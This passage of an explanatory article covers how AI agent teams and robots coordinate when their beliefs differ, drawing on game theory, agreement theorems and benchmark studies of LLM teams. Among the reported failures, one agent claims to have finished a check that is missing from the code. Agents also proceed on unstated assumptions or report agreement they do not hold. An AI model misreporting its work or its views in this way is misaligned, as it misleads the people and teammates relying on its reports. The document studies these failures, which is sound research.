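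This advantage may not carry over to AI agents with a fully shared objective. In Che and Kartik's model, the adviser's effort reduces only its own payoff while both benefit from the result, so a like-minded adviser does too little work. If the team's payoff counts every member's effort, a like-minded agent has no such reason to hold back. Disagreement can still make an agent more willing to investigate, but mainly because the agent expects the team to do worse without the investigation. With s = 4, robot A would value a perfect inspection of the exits at 2 if its partner shared its beliefs, because the inspection would raise the expected payoff from 8 to 10. With B as its partner, A would value the same inspection at 6, because without it they would split up and get 4.

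### How often do AI teams fail this way?

Studies of failed AI teams can give only a rough answer, because they usually record what agents did, not the probabilities they assigned. *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) classifies the failures in more than 1,600 recorded runs of seven popular frameworks for building LLM teams. Its classification, MAST, attributes 44.2% of failures to system design, 32.3% to misalignment between agents, and 23.5% to poor checking of the work.

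Few of the failures clearly involved different beliefs. The closest categories are acting on a wrong assumption instead of asking (6.8%), ignoring another agent's input (1.9%) and withholding information (0.85%), which together make up less than a tenth of the total. Even these don't require two agents to disagree, since an agent can make a wrong assumption that its teammates share. But differences in belief may have caused some of the failures that MAST counts under other headings. The agents ran on models from the GPT-4 and Claude 3 generations, so the percentages may not apply to current teams.

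*CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gave agents more opportunity to form different pictures of the work. Each of the 652 tasks is to add two new features to the same open-source program. The features are compatible, but adding them usually requires changes to overlapping code. Two agents got one feature each and worked on separate copies of the program. They could send each other messages at any time but couldn't see each other's code. A task counted as a success only if the combined code passed the tests for both features. For comparison, a single agent built both features.

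| Model | Success rate of one agent | Success rate of two agents |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 48% | 28% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 47% | 26% |
| MiniMax-M2 | 36% | 14% |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 22% | 13% |
| Qwen3-30B | 6% | 5% |

The pairs did worse even though they had twice as many actions available as a single agent, up to 100 per agent. But the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of different beliefs. A single agent could see all of its own code and had read the descriptions of both features, whereas each member of a pair had read only one. The members of a pair shared a score but had instructions to build different features.

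Messages helped the agents avoid conflicting edits but didn't improve their final success rate. With GPT-5, the share of tasks that succeeded after an ordinary merge of the two agents' code was 13.9% without messages and 20.4% with them. But once software had resolved the remaining simple conflicts, the success rate was 27.9% with or without messages. In one failed run, the agents agreed on which lines each would edit but never discussed the values their code should use.

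Khatua and colleagues read 50 of the failed runs to find out why coordination broke down. They attributed 26% to poor communication, such as a direct question that went unanswered, and 32% to broken commitments. In one of these, an agent promised to add a check at particular lines and later reported that it had finished, but the check was missing from the combined code. They attributed the largest share, 42%, to wrong expectations, where one agent had clearly explained what it was doing and the other carried on as if that work weren't happening. These percentages depend on the researchers' interpretation of a small sample, and all the models date from 2025.

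### What were the agents wrong about?

In the two-exit example, A and B disagree about the task itself because they have different beliefs about which exit is open. They could also split up because one of them has stale information. If East has collapsed since A found it open, a recent message would correct A's belief. Or both robots might believe that East is open but fail to meet there because A wrongly expects B to go West. Learning more about the exits would help only in the first two cases.

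*Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (Shekkizhar, Jwalapuram and colleagues, 2026) found false and stale beliefs in teams running on much newer models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. The study covered more than 2,500 runs in which each agent had private files and acted for a different person or organisation. The agents had cooperative goals in 374 of the 488 scenarios. In one legal case, an agent reported that it hadn't reviewed an expert's report and a spreadsheet because nobody had provided them, but teammates it had never contacted had both documents.

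Lead agents also routinely submitted their work before teammates had answered their questions, and did so more often in larger teams. Sometimes they asked a teammate to analyse a document that only the lead agent had. One teammate replied that it didn't have the contract and that the file was probably on the lead agent's machine, but others based their analysis on assumptions without mentioning that the document was missing. The messaging system did not reconcile what two agents believed, and a fact could appear in their conversation without reaching the record that either of them filed.

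The wrong expectations in *CooperBench* are harder to correct with more messages, because the partner had already sent the relevant one. An agent must also predict what its partner will do next, and it can reason too much or too little about this. Suppose the two robots could try again after splitting up. They would meet only if one switched exits and the other stayed. If each expects the other to stay, both switch, and if each expects the other to switch, both stay. *Adaptive Theory of Mind for LLM-based Multi-Agent Coordination* (2026) reports similar failures in repeated games between LLM agents, in which many unsuccessful pairs kept alternating between the same two options. Agents coordinated best when the depth of their reasoning about each other was well matched.

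An agent with wrong beliefs about its teammates can do more harm than good. *Smart Alone, Blind Together* (2026) compares a coordinator that acts on its beliefs about each teammate with one that does nothing. In the simplest version, the effects of the coordinator's actions add up. If acting on a confident but wrong belief loses L times as much as acting on a correct one gains, the coordinator helps the team only if it is right about more than L/(1 + L) of its teammates. That threshold is one-half when L is 1. It rises to three-quarters when L is 3, so a coordinator that is right about 70% of its teammates would then help the team more by doing nothing.

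## Can honest agents reach the same view by talking?

A coordinator that might be wrong about its teammates could ask them what they know. Robot A put the probability that East is passable at 0.8 and Robot B put it at 0.3, but they had no time to ask each other. If they can talk and both are honest, whether they end up agreeing depends on where their beliefs came from.

Suppose both robots started at 0.5 and then saw independent evidence, such as smoke in different corridors. A's odds for East are now 4 to 1, so its evidence must have multiplied the odds by 4. B's odds are 3 to 7, so its evidence multiplied them by 3/7. Together, the two pieces of evidence give odds of 4 × 3/7 = 12/7, a probability of about 0.63. Both robots go East, for an expected payoff of 6.3.

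Two honest agents can reach a shared probability without describing what they saw, because each can infer the strength of the other's evidence from the probability it reports. But they need to know whether their evidence overlaps. If both report 0.7 from independent evidence, their odds multiply to 49 to 9 and both should move to 0.84, but they should stay at 0.7 if they both read the same sensor.

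Now suppose that 0.8 and 0.3 were the robots' priors and neither has seen any evidence. Like the agents in the pump example who started from different priors, they have no evidence to exchange, and A's odds for East will stay about 9.3 times B's whatever evidence they see together. With a sensor that is right 60% of the time, they would still favor different exits, whichever exit it indicated. The sensor from the earlier example, which is right 80% of the time, could lead both to favor East, but they would still disagree about how likely East was to be open.

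### Aumann's theorem

In *Agreeing to Disagree* (1976), Robert Aumann proved that two agents must assign the same probability to an event if they have a common prior, update it correctly on what they learn, and their current probabilities for the event are common knowledge. Neither agent has to know what evidence the other has seen.

The proof starts from a list of all possible states of the world. Each agent's information divides the list into groups. The agent knows which group contains the true state, but not which state in the group it is. If the agents' probabilities for the event are common knowledge, it is also common knowledge that the true state lies in some set S with the following properties. S is made up of whole groups of A's, and A would assign the event the same probability, p, in each of them. The probability of the event within S is an average of its probabilities in those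 groups, so it is also p. S is also made up of whole groups of B's, in each of which B would assign the event probability q, so by the same reasoning its probability within S is q. Because the agents have the same prior, the probability of the event within S is the same for both, so p = q.

Real agents never have perfect common knowledge, but *Delta-Epsilon-Common Knowledge and Quantitative Agreement Theorems* (2026) proves that approximate common knowledge still limits how far apart the two probabilities can be.

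### Agreeing one announcement at a time

In *We Can't Disagree Forever* (1982), the economists John Geanakoplos and Heraklis Polemarchakis explained how agents could reach agreement by talking. The agents take turns announcing their current probability for an event. After each announcement, the other agent rules out any state in which the speaker would have announced something else. If the number of possible states is finite, they eventually announce the same probability.

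For example, two robots know that one of nine valves is leaking, each equally likely, and that the leak is dangerous only at valve 3 or 4. Robot A can tell only whether the leak is at valves 1–3, 4–6 or 7–9, and robot B can tell only whether it is at 1–4, 5–8 or 9. The leak is at valve 1, so A thinks the probability of danger is 1/3 and B thinks it is 1/2.

1. A announces 1/3. It would have announced 0 if the leak were at valves 7–9, so B can rule those out. B already knew this and stays at 1/2.
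2. B announces 1/2. It would have announced 0 if the leak were at valve 5 or 6, so A can rule those out. A already knew this too and stays at 1/3.
3. A announces 1/3 again. If the leak were at valve 4, A would have known it by now and announced 1. B therefore rules out valve 4, and its probability falls to 1/3.

A's second announcement was the same as its first, but it changed B's mind because it showed B that B's own announcement hadn't changed A's view.

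However, agents can agree without using all their evidence. Suppose there are two lights, each equally likely to be red or green, and each robot sees a different one. East is passable only if the lights match. Whatever color a robot sees, it gives East a 0.5 probability of being passable. Both robots announce 0.5, agree at once and have an expected payoff of 5. If they had shared the colors, they would have known which exit was open and received 10.

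### How many messages does agreement take?

Aaronson (2005) showed in *The Complexity of Agreement* that two agents with a common prior will agree to within ε, with probability at least 1 − δ, after exchanging at most 1/(δε²) messages. To agree to within 0.1 with probability 0.9, they need at most 1/(0.1 × 0.01) = 1,000 messages. This limit doesn't depend on how much the agents know.

The proof uses the average, over all possible states, of the square of the latest estimate. When one agent announces its estimate, the other combines it with its own information to form a new estimate. The average square then rises by the average squared difference between the two estimates. As long as the agents have a probability of more than δ of being more than ε apart, each message raises the average by more than δε². The average can't exceed 1, since estimates lie between 0 and 1, so there can be at most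 1/(δε²) such messages.

The agents can agree without sending exact numbers. Aaronson shows that if they announce only "high", "medium" or "low", relative to what an outside listener would expect, the number of messages needed is of the same order as with exact numbers. *Tractable Agreement Protocols* (2024) proves a related result for agents that tell each other only which action they favor.

Calculating the right response to each message is harder. Aaronson gives a method for agents with limited computing power, but it is far too slow for practical use because its running time grows exponentially with 1/(δ³ε⁶). The probability of agreement is also calculated from the agents' own prior, so they should expect to agree but may not if that prior is badly wrong about the world.

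*Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment* (Nayebi, 2026) considers N agents that must agree, to within ε, on M objectives, each a quantity they have to estimate. In the worst case, they need to exchange at least on the order of MN² log(1/ε) bits, whatever method they use. By this formula, ten agents with ten objectives need 250 times as many bits as two agents with one, for the same ε. Nayebi concludes that giving AI systems all human values is intractable, and that people should instead agree on a small number of them.

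We may learn little about an ordinary team from this bound. Nayebi's framework allows different priors, but the proof in an earlier version of Nayebi (2025) uses agents with a common prior. The proof gives each objective its own set of states, so agreement on one objective never helps the agents agree on another. It also counts each pair of agents separately, whereas a team with a shared message board can inform everyone with one post.

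Two further bounds account for different priors, with ν measuring the distance between them. If the agents' beliefs end up no further apart than they started, the bound is on the order of MN²(ν + log(1/ε)). If the agents first establish a common prior, using messages in which each bit has only a limited effect on beliefs, the bound rises to MN²(Dν + log(1/ε)), where D is the number of possible states. All three bounds assume that the agents know which states each of them can tell apart. Nayebi also gives a method for agents with different priors to agree. They exchange messages until their beliefs are consistent with some common prior, then use that prior for the rest of the conversation. However, two robots with different priors and no private evidence would have nothing to exchange.

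### Must rational agents have the same prior?

A common prior implies that people should expect to be more persuasive than they usually do. In one of Aaronson's examples, Bob thinks there is a 5% chance of useful quantum computers by 2050, and Alice thinks there is a 90% chance. If they have a common prior and Alice tells Bob her estimate, she should expect his new estimate to be 90% on average.

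Even so, Aaronson defends the assumption with an argument from the economists Tyler Cowen and Robin Hanson. If two people have different priors, something must have caused the difference, such as different teachers. Before that, they had the same prior, so they should treat what their teachers told them as evidence. Taken far enough, the argument leaves only differences present at conception. But someone who knows that different genes would have given them the opposite opinion has little reason to trust their own.

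The economist Faruk Gul objected in 1998 that this earlier stage may be fictional, since the agents may never have held the same beliefs. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, also question the assumption of identical priors. They point out that people often still disagree after thorough briefings and joint discussion. This is only weak evidence of different priors, because people may also disagree when they misjudge evidence or are stubborn.

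The dispute matters less for AI agents than what they can tell each other. Copies of one model with the same instructions start with much the same beliefs. Models from different developers have learned from different data, and even if they ought to treat their training as evidence, they can't share all of that evidence in a conversation.

### Agents that agree before sharing what they know

Teams of LLM agents often fail to exchange even the evidence they could easily share. Psychologists use hidden-profile tasks, which Garold Stasser and William Titus introduced in 1985, to study this problem in people. In these tasks, the facts that every member knows favor a wrong option, but each member also knows facts that the others don't, and combining these reveals the right option.

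*Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (Li, Naito and Shirado, 2025) gives an example in which four agents must choose where to evacuate. They all know that West City has hotels with supplies, that East Town has shelter and volunteers, and that a mudslide has blocked the walking trails to North Hill. One agent also knows that the river is almost level with the bridge to West City, and another knows that a dam upstream is about to release water. A third knows that a truck was heading for the tunnel to East Town, and the fourth knows that a fire has blocked the truck. Together, these facts rule out the bridge and the tunnel, so the agents should drive to North Hill.

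Li and colleagues assembled 65 tasks of this kind into a benchmark called HiddenBench and tested 15 models. Groups averaged 30.1% accuracy after discussion, while a single agent with all the facts reached 80.7%. The best groups, running on Gemini 2.5 Pro, reached 67.1%. On three of the tasks, people also did worse after group discussion (38.5%) than when each person had all the facts from the start (60.4%). GPT-4.1 scored 23.3% and 73.3% under the same two conditions.

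Anthropic ran a similar test in August 2026 with groups of four agents choosing between two options, such as two job candidates. Each model took part in 400 episodes. Groups running on Claude Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85% of the time, compared with 17% to 36% for groups running on the other models. Those other groups did worse than chance because the facts known to all four agents favored the wrong option. A single agent with all the facts was right nearly 100% of the time.

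Such groups can fail because their members never mention their private facts, or because they settle on an answer before those facts can have any effect. Li and colleagues tested several remedies on 18 of their tasks:

| Form of discussion | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary discussion | 3.7% | 17.3% |
| An extra agent summarises the discussion after each round | 24.1% | 71.3% |
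| Agents share one or two facts each and a reason to doubt the leading option, then weigh the evidence and vote | 80.0% | 72.7% |
| Each agent reveals everything it knows in the first round | 92.6% | 98.2% |

Agents could use the facts once they had them, so the main problem was getting them into the discussion. Revealing everything works well when each agent has a few facts, but it would be impractical for agents with thousands of pages of documents. Those agents would have to judge what was worth mentioning, as in the third row, without knowing what the others already had.

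Asking agents to share was less effective. In a test on three tasks, Li and colleagues found that GPT-4.1 groups were right 46.7% of the time when told to share all their information, and 36.7% when told only that their information differed. Longer discussions didn't reliably improve accuracy, which fell from 23.3% after 15 rounds to 13.3% after 20. Larger groups did worse, with 51.4% accuracy for three agents and 2.3% for seven, although these groups worked on different tasks.

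Instructing one agent to dissent can keep a group from settling on an answer too early but can also disrupt a group that is working well. A single dissenter among four agents raised GPT-4.1's accuracy from 23.3% to 49.2% but lowered Gemini 2.5 Flash's from 88.9% to 30.6%. Gemini's accuracy in ordinary discussion was only 17.3% on the 18 tasks in the table, so a remedy's effect may depend heavily on which tasks are chosen.

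Agents may also disagree without saying so. *Multi-agent discussion gains less when dissent is withheld* (2026) had each agent give a private answer and a public one, and choose whether to share one of its own documents. Groups gained less from discussion when agents kept their disagreement to themselves. Encouraging groups to listen to a lone dissenter also has a risk, because the dissenter may be lying.

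### Managing the discussion

A coordinator can help without knowing any of the facts. *Consilience* (Babu, Kaur and colleagues, 2026) describes a controller that monitors how confident the agents are, how much they disagree, and whether recent messages contain anything new. Before each message, it chooses an agent and asks it to challenge the leading answer, explain a disagreement or provide new evidence. The best version used simple fixed rules, such as asking for a challenge when the group was confident but had heard little new evidence.

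On HiddenBench, this controller averaged 83% accuracy across 12 models, compared with 26% when agents spoke in a fixed order. Accuracy fell most without the requests to agents who had said little, and changed only slightly without the requests to explain disagreements.

On average, the controlled groups also did 13 percentage points better than agents that had all the facts, but those agents didn't discuss them. The controller also used extra computing, because it tried each type of request on a copy of the discussion before choosing one. The experiment doesn't show how much of the gain would remain with equal computing.

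Human groups benefit from similar help. *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (2026) reports an experiment in which 138 groups of three people did a hidden-profile hiring task. An LLM facilitator increased the share of groups that agreed on the right candidate from 32.6% to 56.5%, although it had no access to the candidates' ratings or the right answer. The facilitator was designed to counter information overload, unequal participation and early agreement, but the experiment doesn't show which of these mattered.

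### Is debate better than voting?

In a hidden-profile task, agents have to talk because each knows something the others don't. But many LLM teams discuss questions on which every agent has the same information. In a typical debate, each agent answers independently, reads the others' answers and arguments, and may then revise its own answer. After several rounds, the team takes a majority vote. Developers can also skip the debate and take a majority vote of the agents' independent answers.

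Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *Debate or Vote*, compared debate and voting using five agents on seven benchmarks. Ferreira, Liu and Zheng (2026), in *Beyond Symmetric Agents*, compared a three-round debate among three agents to a vote on nine independent answers, so both methods generated nine answers. Wunderlich, Kaesberg and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Reasoning Improves Compute Efficiency*, compared the best setups for each method on 1,000 questions, using up to about 20 times as much computation as a single answer takes.

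| Study and model | One agent | Vote | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choi and colleagues, Qwen2.5-7B | 72.1% | 76.9% | 73.8% |
| Choi and colleagues, Llama 3.1 8B | 62.0% | 72.4% | 69.9% |
| Ferreira and colleagues, average of 23 models | 80.4% | 84.8% | 84.4% |
| Wunderlich and colleagues, Llama 3.1 70B | 64.3% | 68.7% | 70.0% |

The debate scores from Choi and colleagues are the best of nine versions, but voting on only the five answers that agents gave before any debate still did better. In the experiments by Ferreira and colleagues, debate used 3.4 times as many tokens in total, mostly because agents reread each other's answers. Nearly all of debate's benefit came from the first exchange.

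Only Wunderlich and colleagues found an advantage for debate, but it was just 1.3 points on 1,000 questions, which could be due to chance. They got a higher score, 71.4%, from a "mixture of agents", in which several agents write answers, others read and combine them, and a final agent produces the team's answer. Combining answers may therefore be more useful than having agents defend their own.

Choi and colleagues explain the weak effect of debate with a simple model. Suppose an agent gives a weight of 6 to the right answer and 4 to a wrong one, so it answers correctly 60% of the time. It then reads five answers from agents like itself and adds 1 to the weight of an answer each time it appears. On average, three of the five are right, so the new weights are 9 and 6, and the agent is still right 60% of the time. A particular debate may make an agent more or less likely to be right, but the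 average accuracy doesn't change. A majority vote does better than 60% because it combines separate answers.

In this model, agents count answers and ignore the quality of the arguments. Real agents sometimes do better than the model predicts. Ferreira and colleagues found that debates corrected more wrong answers than they spoiled right ones, and teams of different models overturned 63.7% of wrong initial majorities. These teams still scored about one point lower than a vote among the same models. Agents can also do worse than predicted. In the worst case that *The Cost of Consensus* (2026) reports, the small model Ministral-3-8B got 20.7% on hard arithmetic problems after debating, compared with 24.7% when it answered once and 48.3% when it checked its own work without seeing other agents' answers.

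Ferreira and colleagues note that earlier studies found debate more useful when agents have different information. But the agents' statements must reflect what they believe, and this can fail even when no agent intends to deceive. In *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?*, Qian (2026) had models, including three versions of GPT-5.6, debate 50 questions of political and social opinion. Agents told to seek common ground reported strong agreement in 71% to 96% of their replies, depending on the team. Agents told to test each other's positions reported strong agreement in only 10% to 19%. Yet under both instructions, agents usually kept their original answers: in more than 90% of comparisons, an agent ended the debate with the answer it had started with. An agent that treated reported agreement as evidence of its partner's beliefs would therefore often have been misled by the effect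 of the partner's instructions.

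## What must agents know about each other before they act together?

Agents that agree on the best plan may still be unwilling to start it if an agent that acts alone would leave the team worse off than if nobody had acted. Each agent then needs some assurance that the other will act too. The robots in the two-exit example with s = 1 didn't need this assurance, because a robot that knew West was open did better by going there whatever its partner did.

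### Private, mutual and common knowledge

Halpern and Moses (1990), in *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment*, rank the ways a group can know a fact. The lowest level is distributed knowledge, which a group has if its members' combined knowledge implies the fact. For example, the two robots that each saw one of two lights had distributed knowledge of which exit was open, though neither knew it. At higher levels, one member knows the fact, then everyone knows it (mutual knowledge), then everyone knows that everyone knows it. Common knowledge, which Aumann's theorem requires, continues this sequence without end.

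A puzzle about muddy children shows why the higher levels matter. Alice and Bob both have mud on their foreheads, and each can see only the other's. Their father announces that at least one of them is muddy, which both already know, and asks each child whether they can prove that they are muddy. Both say no. He asks again, and both say yes. Alice works out that if she were clean, Bob would have seen no mud and answered yes the first time.

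Without the announcement, Alice couldn't have reasoned this way. She knew that someone was muddy, but she didn't know whether Bob knew it too. Halpern and Moses point out that the father would have achieved nothing by telling each child privately. Software agents can get the effect of a public announcement from a shared memory if each can rely on the others to have read it. A shared folder that agents open at different times doesn't have this effect.

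### The coordinated attack problem

Messages that can get lost are a poor substitute for a public announcement. In the coordinated attack problem, which the computer scientist Jim Gray described in 1978, two generals are camped on either side of an enemy. They will win if they attack together and lose if only one attacks. They can communicate only by messenger, whom the enemy may capture, and neither will attack without being sure that the other will.

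General A sends General B the message "attack at dawn", and it arrives. A doesn't know it arrived, so B sends a confirmation. But B doesn't know whether the confirmation arrived, so A has to confirm that, and so on. Each delivery adds one level of knowledge, but no number is enough for both generals to be sure they will attack together.

To prove this, suppose that some plan guaranteed a joint attack after a certain number of deliveries. The sender of the last message attacks without knowing whether it arrived. Since the generals never attack separately, the receiver must attack even if the message didn't arrive. The plan would therefore work with one delivery fewer. Repeating the argument removes every message, but then B would never have heard of the attack. *Common knowledge revisited* shows more generally that where delivery isn't guaranteed, messages can't make anything common knowledge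 that wouldn't have been common knowledge without them.

The generals can do better if they accept a small risk of attacking separately. In *An Epistemic Analysis of Random Coordinated Attack*, Lehnherr and Rajsbaum (2026) study a version of the problem in which agents exchange messages for a fixed number of rounds, R, while an adversary chooses which messages to destroy. All agents must attack if everyone is ready and every message arrives, and none may attack if anyone isn't ready.

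In the best known method, one agent secretly draws a random number k between 1 and R, the number of rounds, and includes it in its messages. Each agent tracks how many levels of knowledge it has reached about everyone's readiness, and attacks if it knows k and has reached at least level k. Two agents' levels never differ by more than one, so they disagree only if their levels differ and k equals the higher one. The adversary can't see k, so its chance of making them disagree is at most 1/R. Lehnherr and Rajsbaum prove that no method can guarantee a lower risk. Ten rounds leave a risk of 10%, and reducing it to 1% takes 100 rounds.

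### How sure is sure enough?

An ordinary radio loses messages by accident, so agents can estimate how likely a message is to arrive and decide whether that chance is high enough to act on. Suppose two robots could lift a fallen beam together. If both lift, each gains G. If only one lifts, it suffers damage worth L and the other gets 0. A robot that expects its partner to lift with probability p should lift if pG is at least (1 − p)L, or equivalently if p is at least L/(L + G). If G is 10, p must be at least one-third when L is 5 and at least 0.8 when L is 40.

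This formula applies when each robot counts only the damage to itself. If the robots share an objective, waiting is also risky, because the partner may lift alone and cause the team a loss of L. The threshold then falls to L/(G + 2L), which is 0.25 for a loss of 5 and 0.44 for a loss of 40, and stays below one-half however large the loss is. Agents that share an objective therefore need less confidence that their partner will act than agents that count only their own losses.

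### Why more confirmations can make things worse

Rubinstein (1989), in *The Electronic Mail Game*, showed that exchanging many confirmations can be very different from having common knowledge. In the beam example, suppose the beam is safe to lift half the time and only robot A can see whether it is. A robot that lifts an unsafe beam also loses 40. The radio loses one message in ten. Each robot counts only its own damage, so it needs a probability of 0.8 before it lifts.

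First, suppose A sends one message when the beam is safe, and B doesn't reply. A can lift, because B receives the message with probability 0.9. B lifts if it hears from A, since it knows that A will lift. When the beam is safe, they lift it together 90% of the time.

Now suppose the radios confirm every message automatically, then confirm the confirmation, and continue until one gets lost. The robots no longer lift at all:

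1. If B has received nothing, the beam is probably unsafe. The probability is 0.5/(0.5 + 0.05) = 0.91, so B waits.
2. If A has sent its message but received no confirmation, either the message got lost (probability 0.1) or the confirmation did (0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09). There is a 0.1/0.19 = 53% chance that B received nothing and is waiting. A can give B's lifting a probability of at most 47%, so A waits too.
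3. If B has received the message but no reply to its confirmation, there is a 53% chance that A never got the confirmation. A would then be waiting, so B waits.

The same calculation applies after 4 messages or 400. Every exchange ends with a lost message, and whoever is waiting for a reply thinks its own last message is slightly more likely to have been lost than the reply. With a single message, A expected no reply, so it learned nothing from not getting one.

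With a shared objective, the robots need a probability of only 0.44, so 47% is enough. If B lifts whenever it has received at least one message, A does best to lift whenever the beam is safe, and both can ignore the later confirmations. When the beam is safe, their expected payoff is 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 40 = 5. But never lifting is still an equilibrium, worth 0, so the robots could get stuck in the worse equilibrium, as Whiff and Poof did. Morris and Shin (1996), in *Approximate Common Knowledge and Co-ordination*, observe that agents can coordinate fairly easily over an unreliable channel if they can be relied on to follow a rule. A designer who programs both robots can give them the better rule.

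### Common p-belief

Monderer and Samet (1989), in *Approximating common knowledge with common beliefs*, proposed common p-belief, a standard that agents can meet in practice. A fact is common p-belief if everyone thinks it has a probability of at least p, everyone thinks with probability at least p that everyone thinks this, and so on without end. Common p-belief has as many levels as common knowledge but allows some doubt at each.

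To establish that a fact is common p-belief, an agent can find one suitable event instead of checking infinitely many levels of belief (Kajii and Morris, 1997, *Common p-Belief*). Whenever the event happens, everyone must give probability at least p to both the event and the fact. In the version with one message, the message's arrival is such an event. B is then certain that it arrived and A gives its arrival probability 0.9, so it is common 0.9-belief that the beam is safe. This is above the 0.8 that selfish robots need. With automatic confirmations, the beam's safety is never common p-belief for any p of one-half or more, however many messages arrive.

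How agents communicate can therefore matter more than how much. *Coordination in an email game without "almost common knowledge"* adds a mediator that informs both players. If each of the mediator's two messages has an independent 10% chance of getting lost, a robot that receives its message assigns a 90% probability to its partner having received the other. Both can then lift without sending confirmations.

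Morris and Shin also give a guarantee that holds for any method of communication. When agents have a common prior and p is below one-half, a fact that is true with probability 1 − δ is common p-belief with probability at least 1 − δ(1 − p)/(1 − 2p). For robots with a shared objective and a possible loss of 40, p is 4/9 and (1 − p)/(1 − 2p) equals 5. If the beam is safe 99% of the time, its safety is common 4/9-belief at least 95% of the time, even with the automatic confirmations. The guarantee doesn't cover selfish robots that need p = 0.8, because p must be below one-half.

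Coordination can be harder when agents choose from a continuous range of actions. In another of Morris and Shin's examples, two generals want to meet on a long street, at the open-air bar at one end if it is dry and at the restaurant at the other end if it is wet. One sees the weather, and the other has a forecast that is occasionally wrong. However accurate the forecast is, in every equilibrium they meet at the same spot whatever the weather. This too depends on their having different payoffs, because neither general counts how his own position affects the other's payoff. If both wanted to maximise the sum of their payoffs, and the forecast were wrong 1% of the time, they would do best if each went to the bar or the restaurant according to his own information.

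### Telling the team when a goal is over

Agents also need to know whether their partners are still pursuing the plan. Cohen and Levesque (1991), in *Teamwork*, compare a convoy with ordinary traffic, where drivers coordinate by following the rules of the road but aren't a team. If a driver in a convoy finds the road ahead closed and turns off without telling the others, they may drive on or stop to search for the missing car.

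*On Acting Together* (Levesque, Cohen and Nunes, 1990) formally sets out joint intention theory, which deals with this problem. Members of a team are jointly committed to a goal if they mutually believe that it hasn't been achieved and that they all want to achieve it. They must keep the goal until they mutually believe that it has been achieved, has become impossible or no longer matters. A member who privately discovers one of these things may stop working towards the goal, but must then try to tell the whole team.

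Tambe (1997), in *Towards Flexible Teamwork*, built this theory into STEAM, a system for coordinating teams of software agents. An agent announces its commitment with a request, and the others confirm that they share it. Everyone must agree to a step that needs the whole team. When only some members carry out a step, the others track whether those members still intend to do it.

The theory requires mutual belief, which has infinitely many levels, so working systems have to approximate it. Nair and Tambe (2005), in *Hybrid BDI-POMDP Framework for Multiagent Teaming*, follow the usual practice of replacing it with one agent's private belief that all its teammates believe a given fact. That belief can be wrong. In one of their test problems, scout helicopters clear a route for transport helicopters. If a scout crashes and the transports don't see it, they may wait at the base indefinitely. The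 duty to report a failure doesn't help if the only agent that knows about it can no longer send a message.

Joint commitments can also require too many messages. *Cooperative Information Sharing to Improve Distributed Learning in Multi-Agent Systems (2011)* objects that the effort of establishing joint beliefs would slow down a large, widely scattered team, and that STEAM has to re-establish commitments among all members when it changes a plan. Pynadath and Tambe (2002), in *The Communicative Multiagent Team Decision Problem*, point out that joint intention theory isn't claimed to produce the best possible teamwork. In one early system, an agent told its teammates as soon as it believed the goal had been achieved, whereas STEAM agents first weigh whether a message is worth sending.

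### Choosing the same action with different beliefs

Vadim Indelman's research group at the Technion in Israel holds that robots with different beliefs, because they have seen different things, can still coordinate if they would all choose the same joint action. The group calls this multi-robot action consistency. The robots have optimal action consistency if that action is also the one that would be best given all their data combined.

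Kundu and colleagues' method, in which robots share data only if their choices might not match, ensures only the first of these. Each robot reasons only as far as what its partner might think it has seen, whereas the generals needed infinitely many levels of such reasoning. This is enough because messages in the model always arrive, so the robots know exactly which data they have in common. A relaxed version accepts a joint action if enough of the possible observations support it, which reduces communication but may leave some risk that the robots' choices won't match.

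Robots can be consistent and still choose badly, like the two that planned to swap places when only a third cell was worth checking. In December 2025, Rafaeli Shimron and Indelman published an algorithm that aims for optimal consistency. They tested it on a grid where two robots try to reduce their uncertainty about which cells are on fire.

For example, suppose the robots can both look at the cell to their right, both look at the cell below, or look at one each. They initially give the right-hand cell a 0.5 probability of fire and the lower one 0.85. Their sensors are correct 75% of the time. Each robot has taken a reading of the right-hand cell, which indicated that it was empty, but hasn't shared it. Each now gives that cell a 0.25 probability of fire. This is closer to 0.5 than 0.85 is, so each thinks both robots should look right again. But the two readings together reduce the probability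 to 0.1, so the lower cell is more uncertain and both should look there.

The algorithm lets each robot allow for the reading it hasn't seen. Robot A would proceed as follows:

1. A works out what B may have seen. Given its own reading, A expects B's sensor to have indicated "empty" with probability 0.25 × 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.75 = 0.625, and "fire" with probability 0.375.
2. A finds the best joint action in each case. If B's reading was "empty", both should look down. If it was "fire", the two readings cancel out, the right-hand cell is back at 0.5, and both should look right. Looking down is therefore optimal with probability 0.625.
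3. A compares this with the confidence its designer requires. If that is 0.6, A chooses to look down. If it is 0.7, A asks to share data.
4. A checks whether B would choose the same action, by repeating the calculation from B's position for each reading B might have. Here B would choose to look down after either reading, so A can be certain that they will match. If a match were too unlikely, the robots would share data.
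5. A estimates how far the result it can expect from its own data differs from the result it would expect with B's data as well. If the difference is large, the robots share data even though they have already settled on the same action.

Rafaeli Shimron and Indelman multiply the probabilities from steps 2 and 4 to get the probability of optimal consistency. That is correct here because one of them is 1. In general, both probabilities depend on what B saw, so they aren't independent and their product may be too high or too low.

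In the larger test, the robots planned four times on a grid of 16 cells, and each started with two unshared observations. The scores measure how certain the robots became about the fires, and scores closer to zero are better.

| Method | Choices that didn't match | Planning sessions with communication | Score with all data combined | Score with each robot's own data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share everything | 0% | 100% | −7.44 | −7.44 and −7.44 |
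| Share nothing | 50% | 0% | −7.57 | −7.95 and −8.18 |
| Relaxed method of Kundu and colleagues | 25% | 12.5% | −7.55 | −7.89 and −7.93 |
| New algorithm, less sharing | 25% | 12.5% | −7.45 | −7.89 and −8.08 |
| New algorithm, more sharing | 25% | 62.5% | −7.42 | −7.76 and −7.81 |

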